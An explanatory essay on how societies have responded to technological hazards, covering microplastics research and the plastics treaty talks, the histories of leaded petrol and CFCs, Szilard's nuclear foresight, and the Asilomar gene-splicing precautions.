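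Figures in the original paper strengthen this objection. The chemicals dissolved 99.4 percent of the liver and kidney tissue, leaving about 3 milligrams of each half-gram sample, but they left about 41 milligrams of each brain sample. The plastic reported in a 2024 brain sample comes to about 2.5 milligrams, or 6 percent of that residue, and the share for livers and kidneys is about 7 percent. Nihart and colleagues took the match between residue and plastic as support for their measurements, but one would also expect it if the machine counted a small, fairly constant share of any undissolved tissue as plastic.

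Some of the other criticism is less convincing. Monikh and colleagues calculated that the result implied more than a quadrillion flakes of polyethylene in each gram of brain and questioned whether they could fit. The flakes are so small that they would fill less than 1 percent of the tissue, even at the concentration used in the calculation, which was about 1.4 times the 2024 median. Contamination from storage is also not a good explanation for the rise over time. The 2024 samples contained more plastic than the 2016 samples, even though they had been stored for only a few months and the 2016 samples for at least seven years.

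The brain study's researchers have not withdrawn their main claims. Matthew Campen, its senior author, told the Guardian that most of the criticism was conjecture without data. In *The hidden world of nanoplastics colliding with neurodegenerative diseases*, West and colleagues (2026), including Campen, accept that such tests may overstate some plastics but say the tests may also miss others. They still hold that levels are rising and that older people do not have more plastic than younger ones. The lack of a difference by age would make sense if the body clears plastic about as fast as it takes it in, or if part of the reading was not plastic.

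More than 30 scientists have since called for at least two strong, independent tests on each sample, according to Imperial College London's *Experts urge caution over microplastics in tissue claims*. They think people probably take in plastic particles, and several of the critics agree that some reach our tissues, but the amount and the harm are both uncertain. In March, the Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences' *Microplastics, forever chemicals and other contaminants* (2026) concluded that nobody had yet established whether the particles affect human health, or at what level. In September, The Transmitter's *Measuring plastic in the brain* (2026) described the methods as better but still incomplete.

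That uncertainty is not evidence of safety. Many chemicals in plastic are easier to measure than the particles, and scientists know more about them. There is a good case for reducing some exposures now, but not for telling people that their brains contain a spoonful of plastic.

### The treaty talks

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly agreed to negotiate a binding treaty covering plastic from production to disposal. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) says the talks were meant to finish in two years. Talks in Busan, South Korea, ended without agreement in late 2024, and another round in Geneva collapsed in August 2025.

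Countries negotiating a UN plastics treaty disagreed mainly over whether to limit production. A large group wanted limits, while oil producers wanted a treaty about managing waste. According to The New Indian Express' *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum*, countries also disagreed about money and whether the rules should be binding. Because negotiators sought consensus, a small group could block a text that most countries supported. The chair resigned in October 2025.

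In February 2026, after failing for hours to agree on a candidate, countries voted to make the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano the new chair of the plastics treaty talks. Some campaigners hoped this would lead to voting on the treaty itself. Voting could produce a text, but a country that voted against it could refuse to join, and those most likely to refuse include major producers.

Cordano then wrote a guide for negotiators, including wording they could use to keep production out of the treaty. The American and Saudi governments oppose production limits, while about 100 countries want the treaty to address production growth, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report of 5 December 2026. Environmental groups said the guide favoured the industry. Cordano replied that everyone had to be able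 to accept the result. Delegates planned to discuss the guide the following week, and formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

### Why plastic is hard to control

The treaty that protects the ozone layer covered a few chemicals made by a small number of companies. Many companies in many countries make plastic, and it is used in products as different as heart valves and crisp packets, so a rule that makes sense for one product can make no sense for another.

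No single material can replace plastic. Glass can replace it in milk bottles but not in wire insulation, and making and transporting substitutes can cause more warming. In 2024, Fanran Meng and colleagues compared plastics with alternatives in 16 uses and found that plastics caused lower greenhouse gas emissions in 15 of them. They did not count the harm from litter, so the result does not show that plastic is better overall, but it does mean that banning plastic everywhere could increase warming.

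Plastic is so cheap that companies have little reason to use less of it and waste collectors often have little reason to pick it up. Small charges can reduce the use of particular products. After England required large shops to charge 5 pence for a plastic bag in 2015, the main supermarkets' sales of single-use bags fell by more than 95 percent. Shoppers could easily bring a bag from home instead. But bags are a tiny part of all plastic by weight, and governments would have to find a workable measure for thousands of other products.

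Geyer and colleagues calculated that if recycling and burning kept growing at their recent rates, by 2050 the world would recycle 44 percent of its non-textile plastic waste, burn 50 percent and discard 6 percent. The total in landfills and the environment would still rise from 4.9 billion tonnes to about 12 billion because of the plastic discarded before then. Burning a tonne of polyethylene also produces about three tonnes of carbon dioxide.

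## Leaded petrol and CFCs, two inventions by the same chemist

Thomas Midgley made both of his best-known inventions for the American carmaker General Motors (GM). In December 1921 his laboratory found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, and in 1928 he developed the first CFC refrigerant. Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, but the United States took more than fifty years to start removing it. The first warning about CFCs came more than forty years after their invention, and governments agreed to limit them thirteen years later. Smil (2023) puts the two at opposite ends of a range from dangers known at the start to dangers discovered decades later. They are useful to compare because they had much else in common, including a manufacturer, the chemical company DuPont.

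### The letters of 1922

An engine knocks when fuel ignites too early in the cylinder. Knocking limits how far the engine can compress its fuel, and so how much power it gets from a gallon. Adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of fuel prevented knocking for about a penny, according to *ETHYL*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the additive.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told the US Public Health Service that leaded petrol would be a "serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang in the lowest layer of air on busy streets. The Surgeon General then asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered the effect of tiny daily doses that build up in the body. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, quotes Midgley's reply that GM had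 given the question "very serious consideration", "although no actual experimental data has ...". Midgley expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

Clark's letter was an unusually good early warning because it named the poison, how it would reach people and where they would breathe it. GM began selling leaded petrol four months later, in February 1923. Midgley had suffered from lead poisoning in 1922, according to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*.

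### The refinery deaths

Concentrated tetraethyl lead is far more dangerous than the diluted additive in petrol. At Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, workers had to open the reaction vessels between stages and squeeze half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots. DuPont engineers who visited in September 1924 thought the precautions "grossly inadequate". The next month, workers there began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within about a week. Kovarik (2021), in *A century of tragedy*, counts 17 deaths in total at the three companies' plants, while his earlier history gives at least 19.

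On 30 October Midgley poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters and sniffed it for about a minute. He blamed the victims for ignoring instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey stopped sales anyway.

The US Bureau of Mines published reassuring results from animal experiments the following day. GM had paid for the experiments, and the contract let the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, review drafts before publication. Bureau staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" in their letters. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the researchers had ventilated the cages well and had not let dust accumulate, so the animals did not face the hazard that Clark had described.

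The deaths brought the additive to public attention, but they also made it easier for companies to treat the danger as a matter of factory safety. A company could redesign its factory and say it had solved the problem, although this would not reduce lead dust in the street.

### The conference of 1925

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought more than 100 people from industry and public health to Washington. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had refused GM's money to study the additive, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Hamilton asked how anyone could control exposure across a whole country. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether industry should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

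Henderson had also estimated that 30 tons of lead a year would fall on New York's Fifth Avenue. At about 3 grams of lead a gallon and 10 miles to the gallon, roughly 40,000 cars a day would have to drive the avenue's full length to emit that much. His estimate was probably too high, but GM had not tried to estimate the scale of the problem.

Some defenders of leaded petrol privately shared the worry. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, told the conference that 27 months of sales without known poisonings showed the fuel was safe. A week earlier he had written to the Public Health Service that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to keep lead out of public use, but that human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

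Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. In seven months the committee examined 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning, and concluded in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might produce chronic disease, and said the research must continue.

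One member, Reid Hunt, had estimated that traffic would put about 0.02 micrograms of lead in each cubic metre of air. He relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. When public health officials measured city air around 1961, they found 1.4 to 25 micrograms, or 70 to 1,250 times as much. (Kovarik's article gives milligrams, which must be an error.) Growth in traffic explains part of the difference, but the estimate also relied on engines continuing to retain lead, which cannot build up in them indefinitely.

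A careful official could have read the committee's report in 1926 and allowed sales for a few more years. But the Public Health Service never carried out the long-term study the committee had asked for, which makes what came next much harder to defend.

### The alternatives

In April 1925 Midgley told a meeting of chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available that could prevent knock, although he knew of others. In October 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30 percent alcohol and told the engineers that the fuel burned cleanly and did not knock. A Commerce Department report printed just before the Washington conference listed two dozen other industrial countries where drivers routinely used alcohol blends. Oil companies were also selling blends with benzene and learning to refine better petrol.

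Whether alcohol was a practical alternative depended on its price. Midgley put the cost of making it from farm waste at two dollars a gallon. Ford, a rival of GM, told a member of the committee that producers could make it for 10 to 20 cents. Petrol then cost about 20 cents a gallon, so adding 10 percent alcohol would have nearly doubled the price on Midgley's figure and added nothing on Ford's. The conference might have looked into this, but the organisers dropped the discussion of alternatives and ended the meeting in a day.

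GM also preferred lead because it could control the additive, but not alcohol, through patents. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could bring in $36 million a year from a fifth of the market. However, a ban on lead would not have guaranteed a harmless fuel, because benzene, one of the main alternatives, causes leukaemia.

### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who became Ethyl's medical director, told the 1925 conference that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public. This left critics to prove harm, which required research, and for the next forty years the companies paid for nearly all of that research. Most of it came from Kehoe's laboratory.

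His method also made harm difficult to find. He compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who had other jobs in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead was normal. If harm rises in proportion to dose, a comparison of this kind measures

difference in harm = *b* × (*D* − *D*₀)

where *b* is the harm per unit of lead, *D* is the dose in the exposed group and *D*₀ is the dose in the comparison group. If the comparison group has half as much lead, the study misses half the harm. If both groups have the same amount, it finds nothing, however badly lead is hurting everyone.

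After critics pointed out the flaw, Kehoe went to a farming village outside Mexico City to find people without industrial exposure. The villagers had lead in their bodies too, perhaps from glazed pottery, and he took this as proof that lead was natural. He argued that the body could cope with it below a threshold, which he set at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. Doctors used that figure until about 1980.

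### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had been using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth, ended Kehoe's dominance of the subject. Lead from the air, clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. This let him measure how little lead there had been before people began to spread it. In 1965 he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount, and that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that other scientists could demolish it.

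Patterson soon lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. But lead was first removed from American petrol because it ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. GM chose converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut three other pollutants by 90 percent. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer stood to lose money if lead was removed. New cars that needed unleaded petrol went on sale in the United States from 1975.

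The Environmental Protection Agency had also ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol to protect health. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and a panel of judges threw out the regulation in 1974. The full court restored it in 1976, holding that the law allowed the agency to act before anyone had proved harm, which was the opposite of Kehoe's rule.

The best-known evidence on children came in 1979, when Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a study of milk teeth, which store lead for years after it has left the blood. They collected teeth from more than 2,000 children near Boston and compared 58 whose teeth contained the most lead with 100 whose teeth contained the least. The high-lead group scored 4 to 5 IQ points lower, after allowing for differences between the families.

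Companies called the difference small, which is true for one child, but it matters more across a population. If average IQ is 100 with a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 percent of people score below 70 and the same share score above 130. If everyone's IQ fell by 5 points, about 4.8 percent would score below 70 and 1.0 percent above 130.

Two official inquiries later cleared Needleman of accusations about his data. He co-wrote the account with Gee and had reason to resent the industry, but other researchers replicated his main finding in several countries.

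Reducing the lead in petrol helped show how much of the lead in people's blood came from petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, American refiners cut their use of lead by 50 percent, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. If nothing else had changed, petrol would have been the source of about three-quarters of the lead in people's blood. Food companies were also removing lead solder from cans, so the true share was probably lower. The average blood lead of children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, the year the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles.

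Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### Estimating the damage

Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person. They used blood lead measurements from national surveys that began in 1976, estimated earlier levels from leaded petrol sales, and converted lead levels into IQ loss with a curve from previous studies. The estimated loss was greatest for people born in the late 1960s, at nearly 6 points on average. The total depends heavily on that curve, and some of the lead in people's blood came from paint and pipes.

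Deaths are harder to estimate. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues (2018) followed 14,289 American adults whose blood was sampled between 1988 and 1994. Those with 6.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood were about 70 percent more likely to die of heart disease or stroke over the next two decades than those with 1.0, after adjustment for age, smoking, income and other risks. The researchers calculated from such differences that about 29 percent of American deaths from these diseases, or 256,000 a year, would not have happened if everyone had had very little lead in their blood. This assumes that lead caused the whole difference. Poorer people tend to have more lead in their blood, and also more heart disease for reasons unrelated to lead, and adjusting for income may not fully correct for this.

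Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimate that lead exposure killed 5.5 million people worldwide in 2019, with a range from 2.3 to 8.3 million. An earlier international estimate was about 0.9 million, largely because it counted only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure. Both figures also include lead from batteries, cookware, paint and old mines. Leaded petrol has very probably killed millions of people over a century, but nobody has a reliable total.

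### The safe refrigerant

Refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. GM owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire and wanted a safer refrigerant. Midgley and his colleagues chose a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that was neither flammable nor poisonous. Midgley demonstrated both properties at a chemists' meeting in 1930 by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

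This performance was like the one in 1924, but this time the product really was safe for the people who used it. Manufacturers later put CFCs in air conditioners, foams and spray cans.

No one could reasonably have objected to CFCs in 1930. The first good account of how the ozone layer forms appeared only that year, and nobody had reason to connect the ozone layer with refrigerators. James Lovelock, a British scientist who had found CFCs in the air across the Atlantic, knew more about CFCs in the atmosphere than almost anybody. Even he wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

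### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule. A thin layer of it, mostly between 15 and 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into this layer. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom, which starts a cycle:

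Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, it passes that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone. The cycle repeats until the chlorine ends up in a more stable compound. The usual estimate is that one chlorine atom destroys 100,000 ozone molecules on average, which corresponds to a one in 100,000 chance of the cycle ending on each round.

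Ozone loss is much worse over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air over the continent, and the air gets cold enough for clouds to form high in the atmosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from its stable compounds. The cycle that destroys ozone also needs sunlight, as NASA's *2026 Antarctic OMPS and MERRA-2 Ozone* explains, so the hole starts to grow in August, when the sun returns.

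### From prediction to treaty

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the chlorine theory. They had asked what happens to CFCs and found nothing in the lower atmosphere that would remove them. They soon estimated that if production continued at the same rate, the world would eventually lose 7 to 13 percent of its ozone.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. Meanwhile, the danger seemed to shrink as chemists refined their models. By 1984 the American national academies expected an eventual ozone loss of only 2 to 4 percent.

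In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the ozone above their British research station in Antarctica had fallen by about a third each spring. None of the models had predicted this, because they left out reactions on cloud particles. Molina and Rowland had foreseen the mechanism early enough for governments to act, but they had not foreseen where the worst damage would occur or how suddenly.

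Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Research aircraft were still flying through the ozone hole that month to find out whether chlorine had caused it, so the negotiators agreed to cut CFCs before they had proof. The first version was too weak, requiring rich countries only to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for their conversion. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, about half of it new money. It also says that 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

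Scientists have also detected cheating on the treaty. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that one CFC was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Other researchers traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and within about two years it had mostly stopped.

### The world without the treaty

In a 2009 paper, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA modelled what would have happened without controls on CFCs. They assumed that production would grow by 3 percent a year, making it ten times as large in 2065 as in 1987. In their model, the world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and about two-thirds by 2065. By then, fair-skinned people in a city like Washington would have burned in about five minutes of summer sun.

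The model's chemistry is sound, but its assumption that everyone would have kept buying more CFCs for eighty years while sunlight became dangerous is too pessimistic and hard to imagine. The fair comparison is with a later, more expensive response, after far more damage.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 international assessment projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the Antarctic recovery slightly later, by the 2070s. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

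The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the increase to an unusually large polar vortex. It estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

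Some of the remaining trouble comes from a bad forecast by the treaty's negotiators. They exempted chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, expecting that only 0.5 percent would leak and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study that found this use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent leaks. Together, those figures imply emissions about 19 times as large as they would be at the 2000 level of use and the expected leak rate. According to the study, the leaks could delay recovery by 6 to 11 years, to about 2073 in the middle latitudes. A delay of that length from the 2040 date would end by 2051, so the study presumably measures recovery differently, perhaps by the amount of chlorine still in the air.

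### Gases that spare the ozone and warm the climate

Manufacturers first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost none. But many HFCs trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too, so replacing them still reduced warming overall, but demand for cooling kept growing, and HFC use grew with it.

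Scientists knew by about 1990 that HFCs would warm the climate. In 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut them gradually. This response took longer than the one to CFCs, though the warming from HFCs was still small then. The Kigali Amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

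Enforcement is incomplete. Scientists measure more HFC-23, one of the strongest of these gases, in the air than countries' reports account for. At their November 2026 meeting, members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

### Why CFCs were easier to stop

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1923 | about 1930 |
| Early warning | 1922 | 1974 |
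| First measure that substantially reduced the harm | 1975, American cars that needed unleaded petrol | 1989, when the Montreal Protocol took effect |
| Response lag | 53 years | 15 years |
| Time from first sale to that measure | 52 years | about 59 years |

Although governments acted on CFCs much sooner after the warning than they did on lead, the total time from invention to action was no shorter. Nobody knew about the harm from CFCs for 44 years, about as long as companies and officials ignored the harm from lead. If the American spray-can ban of 1978 is counted as the first real measure against CFCs, the lag between warning and action falls to four years.

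The success with CFCs depended more on how much the producers stood to lose than on how few of them there were. People often cite the small number of producers, which did make the negotiations simpler, but even fewer companies made tetraethyl lead. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and could hope to sell the more expensive chemicals that would replace them. Ethyl's main product was the lead additive, and other companies could supply the obvious replacements, alcohol and better refining. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company would not spend $100 million on a new additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. The story is weak evidence because it was told after a good deal of wine, but it fits the way the company behaved.

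DuPont made a promise about CFCs much like Kehoe's. In the mid-1970s it advertised that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs harmed health by destroying ozone. In March 1988, after a large scientific review had found ozone loss well beyond Antarctica, it announced that it would stop. DuPont's promise meant more than Kehoe's because universities and government agencies were doing the research, so the company could not control the evidence.

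The evidence against CFCs was also much easier to grasp than the evidence against lead. Satellite maps showed a hole in the ozone layer larger than the United States, and most people already feared skin cancer. With lead, parents couldn't see that a child had lost five IQ points, and doctors couldn't tell which heart attacks it had caused.

Trade rules also pushed countries to join the Montreal Protocol. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, so staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. Lead from exhausts mostly harms people nearby, so any country could protect its own children without a treaty, but rich countries had little reason to press the others to act. Companies kept selling the lead additive abroad after their home markets closed. In 2010 Innospec, by then the main producer, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to bribing officials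 in Iraq and Indonesia to protect its sales.

### Was the ozone problem unusually easy?

Sceptics reply that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because the problem was easy. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and nobody had to give up refrigerators. In a 2007 comparison with the Kyoto climate treaty, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official American estimates that the ozone treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. By those figures, the United States would have gained even by acting alone, a conclusion no government could reach about fossil fuels.

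This is largely right, and a good reason not to treat the ozone treaty as a typical case. But the problem looked harder at the time. Manufacturers said that good substitutes were years away, and DuPont had cut back its search for them around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, then resumed it in 1986, when rules seemed likely again. The substitutes were available partly because governments had made clear that companies would need them. Lead also had workable substitutes in 1925, so an easy solution is not enough if nobody makes companies use it.

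Luck also limited the damage to the ozone layer. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does, but nobody in 1928 chose chlorine for that reason. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s.

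## Nuclear physics and gene splicing, where scientists acted before any harm

Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs more than forty years after the chemicals were invented. Other scientists have acted much sooner. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to control nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one, and in 1974 molecular biologists suspended some of their own gene-splicing experiments before anyone had fallen ill. Neither case shows that early action prevented a disaster, because Szilard's efforts changed little and the biologists were probably guarding against a danger that did not exist.

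### Szilard's chain reaction

Szilard fled Germany for London in 1933 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction there the same year. In such a reaction, a neutron hits an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons, which hit other nuclei. If each reaction releases two neutrons and both hit another nucleus, the number of reactions doubles every round. After 80 doublings, the total is 2⁸¹ − 1, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is the number of atoms in nearly a kilogram of uranium. This takes about a millionth of a second. If each reaction causes fewer than one more on average, the chain reaction stops.

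In 1934 Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and asked the British authorities to keep it secret, but he did not know of any reaction that would work. Nobody discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, until the end of 1938. Szilard had instead imagined that a neutron would make an atom radioactive and the atom would then give off more neutrons. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the scheme would work. The patent looks brilliant now partly because people leave out the parts that were wrong.

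Katja Grace carried out the interview for a study of whether Szilard deserves his reputation for foresight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published the study. According to MIRI's *New report*, Grace found that Szilard correctly predicted that chain reactions would work, that they would allow bombs thousands of times as strong as any then in use, and that these weapons might prove critical in the conflict with Germany.

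His actions were much less successful. Grace could not establish whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but it did neither. Wellerstein thinks he wanted the military's attention, since a secret patent had to go through people who assessed weapons.

Szilard had more success with secrecy after the discovery of fission. He asked other physicists not to publish the number of neutrons each fission releases, which was now the crucial figure. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and published an average of 3.5 (the accepted figure is now about 2.5). Several countries started nuclear weapons programmes as a result, according to Grace. She thinks Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but the project fell far behind for other reasons.

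His best-known effort is the letter to President Roosevelt that he persuaded Albert Einstein to send in August 1939. Physics World credits it with leading to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Wellerstein disagrees. The letter led to a small committee that paid for experiments, but by 1941 American officials had concluded a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the war. British scientists thought it could be done, but the committee's chairman did not pass on their report. A British visitor then convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and Bush pushed the project into production in late 1942. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have arrived any later without the letter, though he admits this is speculation.

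The letter would be an odd example of precaution even if it had mattered more, because Szilard feared a German bomb and responded by helping his own side build one first.

### The arms race

The scientists' predictions about what would follow the bomb were better than the foresight in Szilard's patent, but they had even less effect. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project, hoping to prevent an arms race. According to a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, summarised by Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*, Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed, but the next month he signed a secret agreement with Churchill to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance.

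In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government the Franck Report. They argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. They predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take the Soviet Union twenty years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

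The Franck committee identified the consequence, its cause and its timing early enough for a government to act, which is as good an example of foresight as any in this subject. Officials used the bomb anyway. A panel of senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, had recommended using it on Japan at once, and a petition that Szilard drafted against it probably never reached President Truman. Bush also warned Truman that September about "a secret arms race on atomic energy".

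Burja and Lerangis go too far when they conclude that experts can reliably affect such decisions only by becoming the people who make them. One reader of Langosco's summary replied that the scientists behind the ozone treaty had no more influence than Bohr or Szilard, but wanted something closer to what governments already wanted. Langosco also cites a study concluding that better policymaking would probably not have saved the attempts at international control in 1945 and 1946, given the politics of the time. Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one, so a friendly announcement from Roosevelt might have changed very little.

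The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s. Treaties and the end of the Cold War then removed most of them. Glaser (2025) told American physicists in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the number was rising again for the first time since the Cold War. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### How gene splicing works, and what people feared

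Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means joining DNA from different organisms. Biologists cut the DNA with an enzyme that acts only at a particular short sequence. One widely used enzyme cuts at the letters GAATTC and leaves a loose strand, AATT, at each cut end. Any two pieces cut this way will stick together, whatever species they came from, and another enzyme seals the join. By chance, a given six-letter sequence turns up about once every 4,096 (4⁶) letters, so almost any organism's DNA has places to cut. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA can copy it every time it divides.

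In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to bacterial DNA. The obvious next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped and settled in someone's intestines, they might carry cancer-causing genes into that person and then spread to others.

The biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and objected. Berg was annoyed, but he asked colleagues about the danger and then shelved the experiment. Pollack thought he would probably have explained the worry away if his own work had been at stake, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a companion to the study of Szilard based partly on interviews with Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore. Berg noticed that others, too, often thought their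 own experiments were safe and other people's were not.

At a conference in 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to splice genes, and biologists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The academy set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, mainly ones that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, and some scientists thought it unnecessary, but as far as Grace could find, everyone observed it.

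Szilard had needed the same unanimity in 1939 and failed to get it. The biologists had the advantage of working in peacetime, without the fear that an enemy like Hitler would finish first. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists other conditions that make such restraint more likely, including a small field, support from journals and respected scientists, and a government that might otherwise step in. The biologists had all of these. The study found only six historical cases even roughly similar to AI development, including Szilard's secrecy campaign and the biologists' pause, so such restraint is unusual.

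### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar on the California coast to decide whether to end the pause. They had very little data. They agreed to let most experiments go ahead, with stricter precautions for those they estimated to be riskier, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. For one class of weakened bacteria, no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory still carrying the spliced DNA. A 100-millilitre flask can hold about 100 billion bacteria, so a spill could still leave about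 1,000 survivors. The guidelines therefore combined weakened bacteria with physical barriers.

Scientists had to follow the guidelines to get NIH money. Companies did not have to, but Grace reports that they followed them more rigorously than most universities. The companies had more money for safety and more to lose from an accident. Fear of lawsuits also influenced the conference. On the last night, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists if their bacteria hurt somebody, and his talk frightened many of the people who would vote on the recommendations the next day.

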